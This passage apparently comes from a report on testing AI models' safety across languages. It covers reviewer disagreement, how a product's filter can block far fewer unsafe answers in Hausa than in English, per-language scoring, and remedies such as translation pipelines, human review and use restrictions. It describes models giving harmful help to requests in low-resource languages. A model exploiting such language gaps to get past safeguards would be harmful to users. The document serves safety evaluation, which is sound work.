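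Reviewers should record whether the model understood each prompt and which language it answered in. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that they contained no usable harmful help, so reviewers could mark them safe. One model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. One answered half the Cantonese prompts fully in English and another 42% in Mandarin. A correct warning in English won't protect a user who can't read it, so a test of usefulness should count it as a failure.

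Clear rules reduce disagreements between reviewers but don't remove them. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and the same person sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. Most languages had very few reviewers, and some had only one. A developer should have a second person grade some of the answers without seeing the first person's verdicts, then publish how often they agreed.

The model and the finished product need separate tests, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Hausa, and the product's filter blocks 80% of those answers in English but only 20% in Hausa. Users would then receive unsafe answers to 2% of these requests in English and 8% in Hausa. Testing only the model would miss this gap, and testing only the product would reveal it but not show that the filter caused it.

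The Canadian team tested a guard model, Granite Guardian, on the prompts from the agent exercise. It flagged between 96.5% and 100% of them in Farsi and Telugu, depending on the category. Seah and colleagues don't report how many ordinary requests it flagged, so it's unclear whether the model would be a practical fix.

The report should give results separately for each language, with the number of prompts and the judge's measured error rates. An average can hide a much lower score in one language. Yong and colleagues point to Vicuna, an older open model that averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across the languages tested but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. Models can also rank differently by average than by lowest score. ChatGPT had a higher average than PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was below PaLM-2's (62.6 against 70.1).

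### Choosing a response to a bad result

*More data* suits a developer that can retrain the model, and the comprehension results help to show which data the model needs. A model that doesn't understand Yoruba needs more Yoruba text, while one that understands harmful requests but answers them needs examples of refusals. Teaching refusals can take much less data than teaching a language. SEALGuard, the Southeast Asian guard model described earlier, used 266,000 requests, whereas models learn languages from billions of tokens.

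Crudely translated training examples made Singapore's LionGuard 2 worse, so quality matters as well as quantity. Improving a model's command of a language without improving its refusals can also increase harm, as the Canadian team expects for Farsi agents. The developer therefore has to repeat the safety test after any such training. A clinic that rents access to a closed model usually can't do this training.

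*Translating through English* is quicker, and an operator can do it without changing the model. The system translates the question into English, gets an answer and translates that back. Each step can introduce an error. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when asked directly in a language and 95% in English. If each translation keeps the important meaning 95% of the time and errors are independent, the user gets a correct answer about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If each translation succeeds only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 77%, which is worse than asking directly. The two methods perform equally well when each translation succeeds about 92% of the time.

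The evidence on translating into English is mixed. In one study described earlier, translating messages into English before classifying them beat a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. But Wong's results on the patient with headaches suggest that changing the language can change the medical advice, and the Malay prompt about forged handwriting shows that translation can remove a sign of harmful intent. Translating also means the operator pays for two translations per question. The operator should test the whole chain, because good separate scores for the translator and the model don't show how their errors combine.

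A human fallback who knows both the language and the subject is the best protection against errors that neither the user nor an automated judge can detect, but it is expensive. If a service gets 20,000 questions a month in one language, reviewing every answer at 92 cents each would cost $18,400. If 1,000 of those questions concern doses, reviewing only the answers to them would cost $920.

That saving depends on the filter finding the dosing questions. If it missed a tenth of them, 100 dosing answers a month would go unreviewed. The service also needs a reviewer available when the question arrives, since a nurse treating a sick child may not be able to wait until morning.

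*Restricting a use* takes little work to set up, but users lose the help the system would have given them. The Rwandan study suggests that blocking all health questions could do more harm than good. A narrower rule, such as refusing to calculate doses for infants, takes away less of that help. It makes most sense where a mistake could be fatal, nobody can check the answers, and testing has found a serious problem or has not yet been done.

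Models can't be relied on to restrict themselves. The reviewers for Telugu thought the safest reply to most of their prompts would have been that the model didn't understand the language well enough to answer, but the models almost never gave that reply. The operator has to build any restriction into the product, which must recognise the language and the topic. A rule for Hindi can fail if the software mistakes Hindi written in Latin letters for English, so the test should include messages written that way.
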